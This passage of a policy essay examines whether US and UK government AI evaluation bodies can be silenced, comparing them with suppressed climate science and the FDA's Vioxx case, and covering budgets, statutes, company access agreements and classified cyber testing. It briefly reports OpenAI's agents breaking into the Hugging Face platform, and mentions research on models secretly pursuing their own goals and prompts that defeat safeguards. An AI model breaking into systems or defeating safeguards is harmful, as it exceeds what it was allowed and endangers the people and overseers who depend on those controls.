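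Letting experts publish without clearance, the usual remedy, would be reckless here because it would also let them publish an attack method. A workable rule would need a reviewer with access to the secret material and no stake in hiding it. An expert who speaks out may also be unable to show proof. Congressional staff could print Cooney's edits beside the original sentences, but an evaluator might only be able to say that somebody changed a secret document and hope that people believe it. The strength of this objection depends on how many of the withheld findings would help an attacker.

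### No settled science

In July 2025 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, complained that the Biden administration had turned NIST into a safety-testing agency. He said the government had lost its way when it used the institute to run "x-risk evals" (tests for threats to human existence) and that NIST should go "back to basics," according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. Members of the House science committee had already raised doubts about the field in December 2023, when they told NIST that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and definitions, according to the Office of Representative Foushee (2023).

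The most careful version of the complaint comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster, they argue, can justify a probability from past cases, from a theory, or from personal judgment. Human extinction through AI has no past cases that resemble it. Nor is there a theory comparable to the physics that helps scientists estimate the danger from asteroids. That leaves judgment, which they regard as guesswork. They add a political principle: the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A defender of the government could build on this:

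1. Experts have no agreed way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.
2. Where experts have no agreed method, elected governments may choose which risks their experts study.
3. Therefore a government that moves its evaluators away from catastrophic risks is setting priorities, not suppressing science.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the first premise, but they don't draw this conclusion. They object to basing public policy on the forecasts, not to research that produces them. The second premise also supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Governments may set priorities even where the science is settled. Broad agreement that the planet is warming, for example, doesn't oblige a government to fund every climate study. Disagreement does give them a plausible innocent reason for dropping a subject.

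That reason applies better to forecasts of what future AI will do, or how likely a catastrophe is, than to measurements of what a tested model did, which others could check by repeating the test. Kratsios wanted NIST to do "measurement science around AI models," so his position is compatible with much of what evaluators do. Ball made a similar point in early 2025 against people who dismissed the risks as science fiction. He cited OpenAI's report that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, a result readers can accept while still disagreeing about the odds of catastrophe.

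The objection therefore weakens the diagnosis when a government drops forecasting, but not when a completed test disappears. It also limits the remedy, since integrity rules protect what experts say about their work but don't guarantee that they can choose what to study. Speaking out would also be less effective, because a divided field is less likely to rally behind a colleague. But the objection doesn't weaken the prediction, because many of Cooney's edits worked by stressing uncertainty, and an official who wanted to soften an AI report would have more real uncertainty to work with.

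Unsettled science also does not justify every change in what government experts study. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that when the UK institute dropped bias as a subject in 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called bias one of AI's "well-established harms." The objection therefore depends on whether governments moved their experts away only from contested forecasts or also stopped them from measuring things that others could check.

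## Whether small, new institutes can be silenced in the same way

Officials who wanted to soften climate science faced established agencies that kept producing papers, data and reports. The US center is a few dozen people inside a standards agency, and no statute establishes it. An administration that wanted to keep its staff quiet could replace the director, hold down the budget, exclude the center from decisions, or let its best staff leave for better-paid jobs, all without creating an edited draft that a journalist could find.

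### Money and staff

ABC News puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, and Transformer puts it at about $15 million. The difference is a loan, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the center to have more money. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The center also had $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends money to federal agencies. Half the loan plus the appropriation makes $15 million. When the loan runs out, the budget will fall back to the lower figure, which is what Congress provides, unless someone finds new money.

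The same loan explains why one source puts the UK institute's budget at almost six times the center's and another at about eight times. The AI Security Institute lists its funding as £66 million a year, or about $86 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. That is 5.7 times a center budget of $15 million and 8.6 times one of $10 million. Both ratios probably understate the gap, because the institute separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. IFP calculates that the center would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its total budget on AI evaluation as Britain does.

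Staff numbers are less exact. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, put the institute's technical experts at "over a hundred" in an October speech (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), and Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times the center's staff. If Narayan and Transformer are counting the same kind of employee, the center has around 30. IFP's cost estimate gives a similar number. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for 29 people and $15 million for 43, before the center bought any computing time.

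The climate agencies are far larger. The figures below for NASA's science directorate and for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which studies weather and climate, are calculated from the cuts that House appropriators proposed for 2027, listed in Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). The NIST figure comes from Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

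| Body | Approximate annual budget | Multiple of the US center at $10 million | Multiple at $15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | $86 million | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| NIST, the center's parent agency | $1.85 billion | 185 | 123 |
| NOAA | $6.2 billion | 620 | 410 |
| NASA science directorate | $7.3 billion | 730 | 490 |

These multiples exaggerate the difference, because climate scientists work in small units too. James Hansen's laboratory, the Goddard Institute for Space Studies, was a small part of NASA, much as the center makes up about half a percent of NIST's budget. Age is a clearer difference. Hansen's laboratory dates from 1961, NOAA from 1970 and Britain's Met Office from 1854, so each has long-running data series that scientists elsewhere rely on. The center is so new that few outsiders have had time to come to depend on its reports.

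### Legal footing

A 1990 act of Congress requires the National Climate Assessment, but the Commerce Department set up the center by executive action, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its mandate in June 2025. Many of the center's current tasks come from the administration's AI Action Plan, which, as IFP notes, recommends them but does not legally require them.

Congress has come closest to recognizing the center in the statement that accompanied its 2026 spending bill. As Federal Budget IQ quotes it, the statement provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for work through the center. Because the statement sets no minimum for the center, the department could spend much less than $10 million on it and still follow the wording.

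Several bills would make the center more secure. U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the furthest along. Representative Jay Obernolte and four colleagues from both parties introduced it on June 18, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is twice the current appropriation, but less than the $27 million the president's budget requested for 2027. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, the increase was prevented by a House rule that keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

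In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Obernolte told FedScoop that the incident underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission." The full House does not seem to have voted on the bill by early December. Even if the bill becomes law, it would only authorize spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

The Great American AI Act is broader and has made less progress. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it as a discussion draft. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would give the center $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits. The draft would also move the center out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors who check AI models. But it would override many state AI laws, and Transformer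 judged in the summer that this left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Its sponsors have since tried to pass it in pieces. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one from July that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers.

A Senate bill would also establish the center in law. It calls for audits by an inspector general and by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The audits could matter more here than the extra money, since NASA's inspector general was one of the few people who could demand records from both sides in the climate dispute.

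Transformer expects a statute to help protect the center from political influence. A statute would certainly make the center harder to abolish, but one that did not require it to publish would still have left the White House free to order the June halt.

The UK institute, a research organization within a government department, has no statute either, and ministers have shown little interest in giving it one. In July 2025, a member of Parliament asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems. In October, Lloyd of Effra (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave much the same answer in *AI Security Institute* to a question about binding regulatory functions.

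The government has since become more willing to legislate on AI, but on other matters. In September 2026 it declined to support a ban on superintelligent AI while exploring narrower security measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary." The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) listed legal changes that day on reporting AI incidents and protecting essential services such as hospitals. These changes would not give the institute its own legal existence.

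### Directors and budgets

The White House reportedly removed one of the center's directors after four days, and a new director can quickly change the work of an office of about 30 people. But a change of director is weak evidence of interference. The UK institute has also changed leaders, and nobody seems to have accused the British government of silencing anyone that way. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025, and by November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were the institute's directors.

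Underfunding silences an institute more slowly. IFP estimates that a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year and that doing everything the AI Action Plan asks would cost $84 million. With $15 million, the center has to leave some tests undone, so there are no findings from them to suppress. The shortage could also explain the missing scores for propaganda in Chinese models, which Representative Ro Khanna complained about. IFP includes such tests in its $26 million version, which the center has never been able to afford.

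The center might have published less than people wanted even without the halt, because publishing also costs money. IFP puts the annual cost of distributing findings, working on international standards and coordinating with industry at $10.2 million, slightly more than the center's whole appropriation.

The budget gives little sign that the administration has been deliberately underfunding the center. Its 2027 request would nearly triple the center's appropriation to $27 million, with $16 million going to new work such as rapid testing of frontier models. Officials wrote the request before Anthropic released its Mythos model and before the publication halt, so it doesn't show what they wanted afterwards. The House proposal, however, would cut $160 million from NIST, the center's parent agency. That is more than ten times the center's 2026 budget, and NIST may not protect a small new office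 if it has to save that much.

### The Mythos and Fable decisions

The clearest example of the center being bypassed is the Commerce Department's decision in the summer of 2026 to restrict exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The center is part of the department and specializes in measuring the hacking abilities at issue, yet its tests apparently had little influence. Transformer, drawing partly on Politico's reporting, describes who did influence the decision.

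Politico named seven officials who gave their views when the White House first responded to Mythos. They included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director who reportedly helped order the publication halt. None of the seven worked at the center. Chris Fall, its director at the time, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Later, Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, while an economic adviser pushed for terms more favorable to the industry. The center also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so the quarrel with Anthropic doesn't fully explain its limited role.

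The companies' own documents suggest that the center was less visible than its British counterpart. According to Transformer, the technical reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the center. This is imperfect evidence, since the center may have passed on results privately. After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic did cite the center's favorable view of its safeguards, so the center's tests may have mattered more by then.

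Much of this has an ordinary explanation, since cabinet members usually decide on export controls with advice from technical staff. NASA's climate scientists did not decide American energy policy either. The administration was also badly prepared. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. That agency is much larger than the center and has its own statute, so officials were not leaving people out only because they were few or new.

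A government may listen to a finding and decide against it, so ignoring experts isn't suppression. But bypassing experts does more harm when they can't publish. If the center had released its test results in June, journalists and members of Congress could have asked why the restrictions were stricter or looser than the results supported. With the halt in force, the results could influence the decision only through the people making it.

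The executive order that President Trump signed in June may make this arrangement permanent. The order gives roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, according to the Office of Senator Budd. But the center may still have some role, since Transformer also found that officials expected it to play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was then preparing.

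### Did size and law protect climate work?

The US climate program had far more money than the center, and the law required its main report, but in 2025 the administration still dismissed about 400 of the report's authors. Someone could fairly conclude that being small and new makes little difference, because a government determined to interfere will do so either way.

The dismissals only partly support this. Volunteers wrote the assessment, so officials could end their work with an email, without laying off staff or closing a laboratory. In that respect the assessment was more like the center than like NOAA. A large agency takes longer to weaken. House appropriators proposed cutting NOAA's budget by about 5 percent in 2027 and NASA's science budget by 18 percent, which would do serious damage but still leave billions of dollars for their work. The NOAA cut alone, roughly $300 million, is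 at least 20 times the center's budget.

The statute didn't prevent the dismissals, but it still sets a deadline for the report, whereas Congress has set no deadline for the center to publish another evaluation.

In Britain, by contrast, an AI Security Institute that is three years old and has no statutory basis reached the head of government and the public within about a day. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29, 2026, and the government published the letter the next day. The institute also announced it on its blog (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,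 calls for global action* (2026). Burnham warned a parliamentary committee about AI on the day the letter was published.

But the letter's warning helped Burnham argue for the international agreement on AI that he wants in 2027, when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies. A harder test would be if the institute found that a model the government was already using in public services was unsafe. Until then, the British case shows only that a small office can be heard when its prime minister wants to listen. Legal protection would matter most under a prime minister who did not want to hear the institute's findings.

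### Leaving for industry

The companies that AI evaluators test would often like to hire them, an advantage few climate scientists had. IFP's cost model uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and IFP warns that the government will need to pay senior researchers more to compete with industry. The AI Security and Innovation Act would cap the number of specially hired technical experts, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove that cap, along with the amendment on funding.

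People also move from AI companies to the government institutes. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI, as did Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer. ABC News reports that the center has lost staff in 2026, but there seems to be no public record of how many left or where they went.

Experts who can find a better-paid job within weeks have less reason to fear a supervisor, which could make them more willing to speak out. In an office of 30 people, three resignations remove a tenth of the staff, and the loss is greater if those three built tests that nobody else fully understands. Officials who need those tests might allow a report to be published rather than lose the people who wrote it.

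That bargaining power disappears when officials would be content for the office to do less, because a resignation then saves them trouble. Resignations also change who is left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the 30 employees would object strongly to a ban on publishing and the other 20 would accept it. If half the objectors and only two of the others leave, 5 of the remaining 23 employees are objectors. Their share has fallen from a third to about a fifth without anyone being fired, and the remaining staff are less likely to complain about the next restriction.

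Leaving makes it easier to talk, though the two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press still asked for anonymity. An evaluator who joins an AI company has a new employer to consider before speaking, and listeners may suspect that a warning about a rival's model serves that employer. Past work at Anthropic may be the reason Collin Burns lost the director's post, so an expert who leaves government for an AI company could be kept from returning under the same administration.

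## Whether AI companies, not politicians, control what experts can report

An AI company can influence an evaluator's findings without hiring the evaluator away, because it owns the model. NASA and NOAA run their own satellites and weather stations, so an oil company that dislikes their findings can't withhold the data. AI evaluators mostly get the models they study from the companies that want to sell them. The company decides whether to provide a new model, sees the results early, and often writes the public account of them. But in the best-documented refusal of 2026, the company seems to have been doing what the White House asked.

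### One evaluation, step by step

MeriTalk reports that Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK institute before launching the model in June 2024. The institute tested the model and passed the results to its American counterpart, under a partnership the two had signed in April. Anthropic then mentioned the tests in a blog post. Outsiders can learn from the passage MeriTalk quotes that the tests took place and who received the results, but not what the institute found.

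Anthropic made the first decision in this chain and could have refused. A company can also give testers access to a model so late that they have to skip some tests. In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and warned that the findings were preliminary because their time and resources had been limited.

The company also chooses which version of the model to give evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that evaluators typically work on development checkpoints before a release, which are versions saved while the model is unfinished. If evaluators find a weakness in a checkpoint, the company can truthfully reply that it released a different version.

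The company also decides how closely testers may examine the model. Testers with what Hurel and colleagues call black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine its internal numbers, design and training data. A tester with black-box access can show that a model gave a dangerous answer, but will have more trouble finding out why.

Companies have respectable reasons to restrict outsiders' access. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of granting it, including theft of the model and accidental exposure. They conclude that developers restrict access because of security concerns, and that evaluators lack information they need. Google supported the paper. Because it deals with private evaluators and independent researchers, it is only indirect evidence about the two government bodies.

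The government bodies seem to get unusually good access. The AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it tools and details of safeguards that they don't make public. Developers also frequently give the US center models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models would do if someone defeated the safeguards. But companies provide this access voluntarily and can withdraw it.

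After the tests, the company usually gets private feedback. This is sensible because a public report on an unfixed security hole would help attackers. Private feedback also lets the company dispute the result or ask for more time. If the company fixes the problem before launch, users are safer, and the finding becomes a brief mention of a past problem. Neither government body can force the company to act if it does nothing.

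The company can describe the tests to the public in its own model report, where it controls the wording and can leave findings out. The government can publish a separate report, but only if officials agree and the terms of access allow it.

### The American agreements

Outsiders can't tell whether the US center's first agreements with AI companies let a company review a report before publication or block its release, because the government doesn't seem to have published the agreements. The center, then still called the AI Safety Institute, announced them in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release." The center would also work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.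 Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as not legally binding.

On May 5, 2026, the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements support testing in classified settings and "voluntary product improvements." The announcement contains nothing about who may publish the results.

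Six days later the announcement was gone. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link first led to an error message and later to the center's site. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* found no public statement from Microsoft, Google or xAI.

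Deleting the page did little to hide the agreements, since news organizations had already reported them and copies of the announcement survive. The companies had no obvious reason to want the page removed, because it made them look cooperative, but officials might have had one. The announcement described the center as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, and within a month President Trump had signed an order giving other agencies a large part in testing. Perhaps someone in the administration objected to the center claiming that role, but this is a guess, and the department may just have been revising the text.

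### What the British memoranda contain

The British government has published three memoranda with AI companies in full. They are short and contain no rules on publishing test results.

| Company and date | Access to models | Confidentiality of findings | Publication of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | No specific promise | No clause | No clause |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | No specific promise | No clause | No clause |
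| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" | No clause | No clause |

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The equivalent passage in the government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is weaker, stating that cooperation "may include" a new program for sharing technical information.

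Google DeepMind promised more in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), under which the company will provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models." But the text doesn't define "priority," and it includes no promise of access before release or of a minimum testing time. The memorandum runs for 36 months and, like the other two, is voluntary and not legally binding.

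These documents neither give a company a veto over the institute's reports nor protect the institute's right to publish them. Rules on publication may be in separate binding agreements, which all three memoranda allow. The one known separate document is a research memorandum covering shared data and joint publications, which the institute announced in AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Its first subjects include monitoring models' written reasoning and studying AI's effects on the economy. Joint authors normally both have to approve a paper, but this arrangement concerns shared research and doesn't show that Google can edit the institute's tests of Google's products.

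Most of the text in the three memoranda is about other things, mainly what the companies can do for Britain. The government and OpenAI planned to explore using AI across government and building computing infrastructure. Google was to explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments and develop another based on England's national curriculum. The Google memorandum provides that taking part won't help or hurt the company in competitions for contracts, which protects rival suppliers more than it protects an evaluator whose findings would embarrass a company that ministers are courting.

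### Who kept Mythos 5.1 from the British testers?

Anthropic appeared to be avoiding its examiners when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute in early September 2026. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some in Britain feared only the US government would get to review the leading models.

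Two weeks after the refusal, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Sean Cairncross, who heads the office, had also reportedly helped order the US center's publication halt in June. The same White House office may therefore have limited both what American experts could publish and what British experts could test.

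A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That aim is reasonable if a new model can find security holes faster than people can close them. The official also gave a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies," and said the request was the policy for every new frontier model. But the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Either the British testers got that model after an American review, or officials didn't apply the policy every time.

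It isn't certain that the request caused Anthropic's refusal. Stan relays Politico's more careful wording, that Anthropic "appears to have agreed so far," and the company declined to comment. But when Anthropic released the model, it said that only a set of American organizations could use it and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. This is more consistent with Anthropic following an official request than with it avoiding the testers.

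On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. American developers could again give the UK institute early access without defying the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal didn't require them to give access, so Anthropic could still choose to withhold its next model from the institute.

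In September 2026, American officials could keep Mythos 5.1 from British testers by asking two companies not to lend it. The officials didn't have to give the testers any instructions, and the testers had no report on the model for anyone to edit. The climate record has no close parallel, because Philip Cooney could only edit reports that somebody had already written.

People outside government cannot easily count the other refusals. Later in September, Kelly said Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, but the public reports name only Mythos 5.1. In January, an MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan, the AI minister, declined to give "a running commentary," citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's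 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that the institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow.

Narayan's answer fits poorly with the institute's original purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations." An evaluation can be accountable without being published in full, for instance if Parliament can question ministers about it. But the member who questioned Narayan did not find out which companies had cooperated.

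The sensitivities evidently don't apply to every model, since officials confirmed the GPT-6 Astra tests, and Henry de Zoete, who directs the institute, acknowledged that it hadn't had access to Mythos 5.1.

### Do companies want the findings hidden?

The technical reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable include findings from the UK institute that the companies could have left out, which is decent evidence against total company control. But readers can't tell what else the testers found, and a company has less reason to hide a weakness once it has fixed it.

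There is also an economic argument that companies will publish even unflattering results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked it out separately in 1981. Imagine three companies whose safeguards score 9, 6 and 3 out of 10 in a government test. Customers know the three scores but not which company got which. If nobody publishes, customers treat each company as a 6, the average, so the company with the 9 gains by publishing its score. Customers then treat the other two as a 4.5, so the company with the 6 gains by publishing too. Customers can then work out that the last company got the 3, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

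This works only if customers know who took the test. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that some bad news can stay hidden when outsiders can't tell whether a company has any news to report. The company with the 3 can keep quiet and let people suppose that nobody tested its model. The British government makes this easier by refusing to say which models the institute has tested. The US center could put some pressure on companies by listing its 40 or more evaluations, even without releasing any results.

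ABC News reported that OpenAI requested more support for the US center. The request suggests that the company sees value in testing, but doesn't show how it would react to a damaging report. OpenAI may expect the center's reports to reassure customers, and it would give up little if it could still decide which models the center tests.

Findings can also reach the public through private evaluators. Hurel and colleagues name several, including METR, which measures how well AI can carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that secretly pursue goals of their own. Both publish their work, and the White House can't silence them by ordering a government office to do so. But they too need access from the companies. When METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications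 and legal staff had to approve the report. It added that this was not true of any other report on its website.

The GPT-5 report shows that a company can obtain a veto over an evaluator's report, and that the evaluator can disclose the veto. The American and British governments could similarly attach a short note to each report stating who reviewed it and whether anyone outside the testing body asked for changes. The note would not reveal security vulnerabilities, and readers would learn much more from it than from the memoranda.

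The June publication halt provides more evidence about whether the White House or the companies controlled what the center could publish in the United States. The center kept releasing assessments of Chinese models, so the halt would have had little practical effect unless it stopped reports on American ones. If the center was preparing such reports, the models' developers evidently hadn't prevented them. If it wasn't, the companies may already have blocked them through their agreements, and the White House halted reports that would not have been published anyway.

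The first possibility seems more likely, because the 2024 joint reports show that the center could publish tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models while both companies were cooperating with it. But the center has since renegotiated both agreements, and outsiders don't know whether the new terms are stricter.

### David Graham and Vioxx

Government scientists were studying companies' products long before AI. In one of the best-known disputes, David Graham, a safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told a Senate committee in November 2004 that his managers had pressed him to change his conclusions about Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. Graham and his colleagues had examined the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care organization, and found that high doses of Vioxx more than tripled the risk of serious heart disease compared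 with a rival drug.

Graham testified that his managers threatened to stop him from presenting the study at a conference. He also described an email in which a senior official suggested he change his conclusions because the FDA wasn't considering a warning against high doses. FDA officials defended their handling of the study as ordinary scientific review. By then Merck had withdrawn Vioxx, after its own clinical trial showed a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes. The Lancet published Graham's study in early 2005.

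Graham mainly blamed the FDA. He thought it treated the drug industry as its client, and that officials who had approved a drug were reluctant to accept that it was dangerous. The agency had approved Vioxx in 1999, and fees from drug companies paid for much of its work on new medicines. It also had to negotiate with Merck over Vioxx's label, which carried no warning about heart risks until April 2002, about two years after a Merck trial had shown signs of them.

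An industry can influence a scientist's findings without contacting the scientist, if their managers depend on the industry or have committed to its product. NASA's climate scientists had less reason to worry about this, because their managers hadn't approved anything the findings called into question. AI evaluators are somewhere in between. Neither government body licenses models, so their managers have no earlier approval to defend. But the US center is supposed to be the industry's main contact in the government, and the British department that signed the Google memorandum also hoped to bring Google's AI into classrooms.

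The Vioxx case is less worrying for AI evaluators in one respect. The FDA could restrict a drug or press for its withdrawal, so Merck had a great deal to lose from an unfavorable finding. AI companies have less to fear from evaluators who can't stop a release, and so less reason to pressure the evaluators' managers. It is also simpler for a company that dislikes its evaluators to refuse to lend them its next model.

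Merck could not block Graham's research on Vioxx by withholding permission, because the drug was already on sale and Kaiser Permanente held the patients' records. When Graham spoke out, it helped that other scientists could judge his evidence and a journal could publish it. He also kept his job at the FDA.

An AI evaluator can get some of the same independence by waiting until a model is on sale and testing it as a paying customer. The result will come too late to affect the launch, the safeguards will be switched on, and the company may change the model before anyone can repeat the test. Still, other researchers could try to do so, which they can't with a secret pre-release version. The British testers didn't have this option with Mythos 5.1 at first, because Anthropic had released it only to American organizations.

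## Whether withholding findings for national security is suppression

When a company lets the government test its AI model, the government may withhold a finding because publishing it would help someone break into, for example, a hospital's computers. If no official dislikes the finding, withholding it for that reason isn't suppression in the sense used here. But an official who does dislike it can give the same reason, and the people who could contradict that official have usually promised to keep quiet.

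### How classification works

A government classifies information when an authorized official decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Then only people with a security clearance who need it for their work may see it. In the United States, presidents, not Congress, set most of the general rules. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, has three levels: confidential if release could cause damage, secret if the damage would be "serious," and top secret if it would be "exceptionally grave."

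Obama's order also limits this power. The official must be able to describe the damage, and must mark the document with their name or position, a reason, and a date or event that ends the secrecy. Officials may not classify information to hide a crime, a mistake or an embarrassment, and they may not classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. American rules therefore already forbid using classification to suppress science, but they are hard to enforce because anyone who wants to check for a violation needs a clearance to read the document.

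Unclassified information can also go unpublished. Agencies don't have to announce everything they know, and someone who wants a particular record usually has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can refuse under one of nine exemptions, only one of which covers classified information.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 classifies one kind of AI testing. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director determines how capable a model must be to count as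 a "covered frontier model." Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the director also decides when to share test results. But "determination" more naturally refers to the capability threshold, and the order separately lets the agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will count as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. Because those partners get the model before the public does, the government's 30 days may end well before the public release. Under the order, none of this can be read as authorizing mandatory licensing.

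The order doesn't end the US center's public reports or even mention the center. The commerce secretary has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The classified process covers hacking ability, so the order gives no reason to stop reporting on biological weapons or propaganda. According to news relayed by Gizmodo, White House officials told the center to pause its reports while agencies carried out the order. The order didn't call for that pause, so the officials were making a separate decision.

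That decision made sense at first, because until the NSA set its threshold, the center couldn't know which results would soon be classified, and nobody can take back a published report. But the 60 days Trump gave the agencies ran out on August 1, and four months later the center doesn't seem to have resumed its reports on American models. If the classified tests were late, officials could have said so without revealing anything else about them.

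### Which results are dangerous to publish

A test of a model's hacking ability produces several kinds of information, and some are much more dangerous than others.

| What a report might contain | How publishing it could do harm | A safer way to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A working attack, or a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards | Readers could copy it | Wait for a fix, then describe the problem without the details |
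| The test tasks | Developers could train a model to pass, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government knows about | Describe the tasks in general and print a few old ones |
| A model's score | Attackers could learn which model to use | Give a range, or compare the model with earlier ones |
| The fact that a test took place | Very little, apart from revealing a company's release plans | Name the model once it is on sale |

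The danger of publishing a finding also depends on who controls the model. If testers get past the safeguards of a model that runs on a company's own computers, the company can usually fix the weakness, and the finding is then much safer to publish. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a weakness in its safeguards is permanent.

Even a dangerous finding may be worth publishing, because defenders can use it too. A hospital that learns a free model can break into a small, poorly protected network has a reason to update its software. Officials have to weigh the benefit to defenders against the help to attackers, and honest officials can disagree about whether to publish.

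They rarely face this problem with climate data, since hiding a temperature record doesn't make anybody safer.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

The joint report on Kimi K3 is useful for checking the security explanation, because the US center published it during the halt. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on July 16 and planned to let anyone download it by July 27. The US center and the UK institute published their results on July 23. According to NIST, they ran two main tests on the model.

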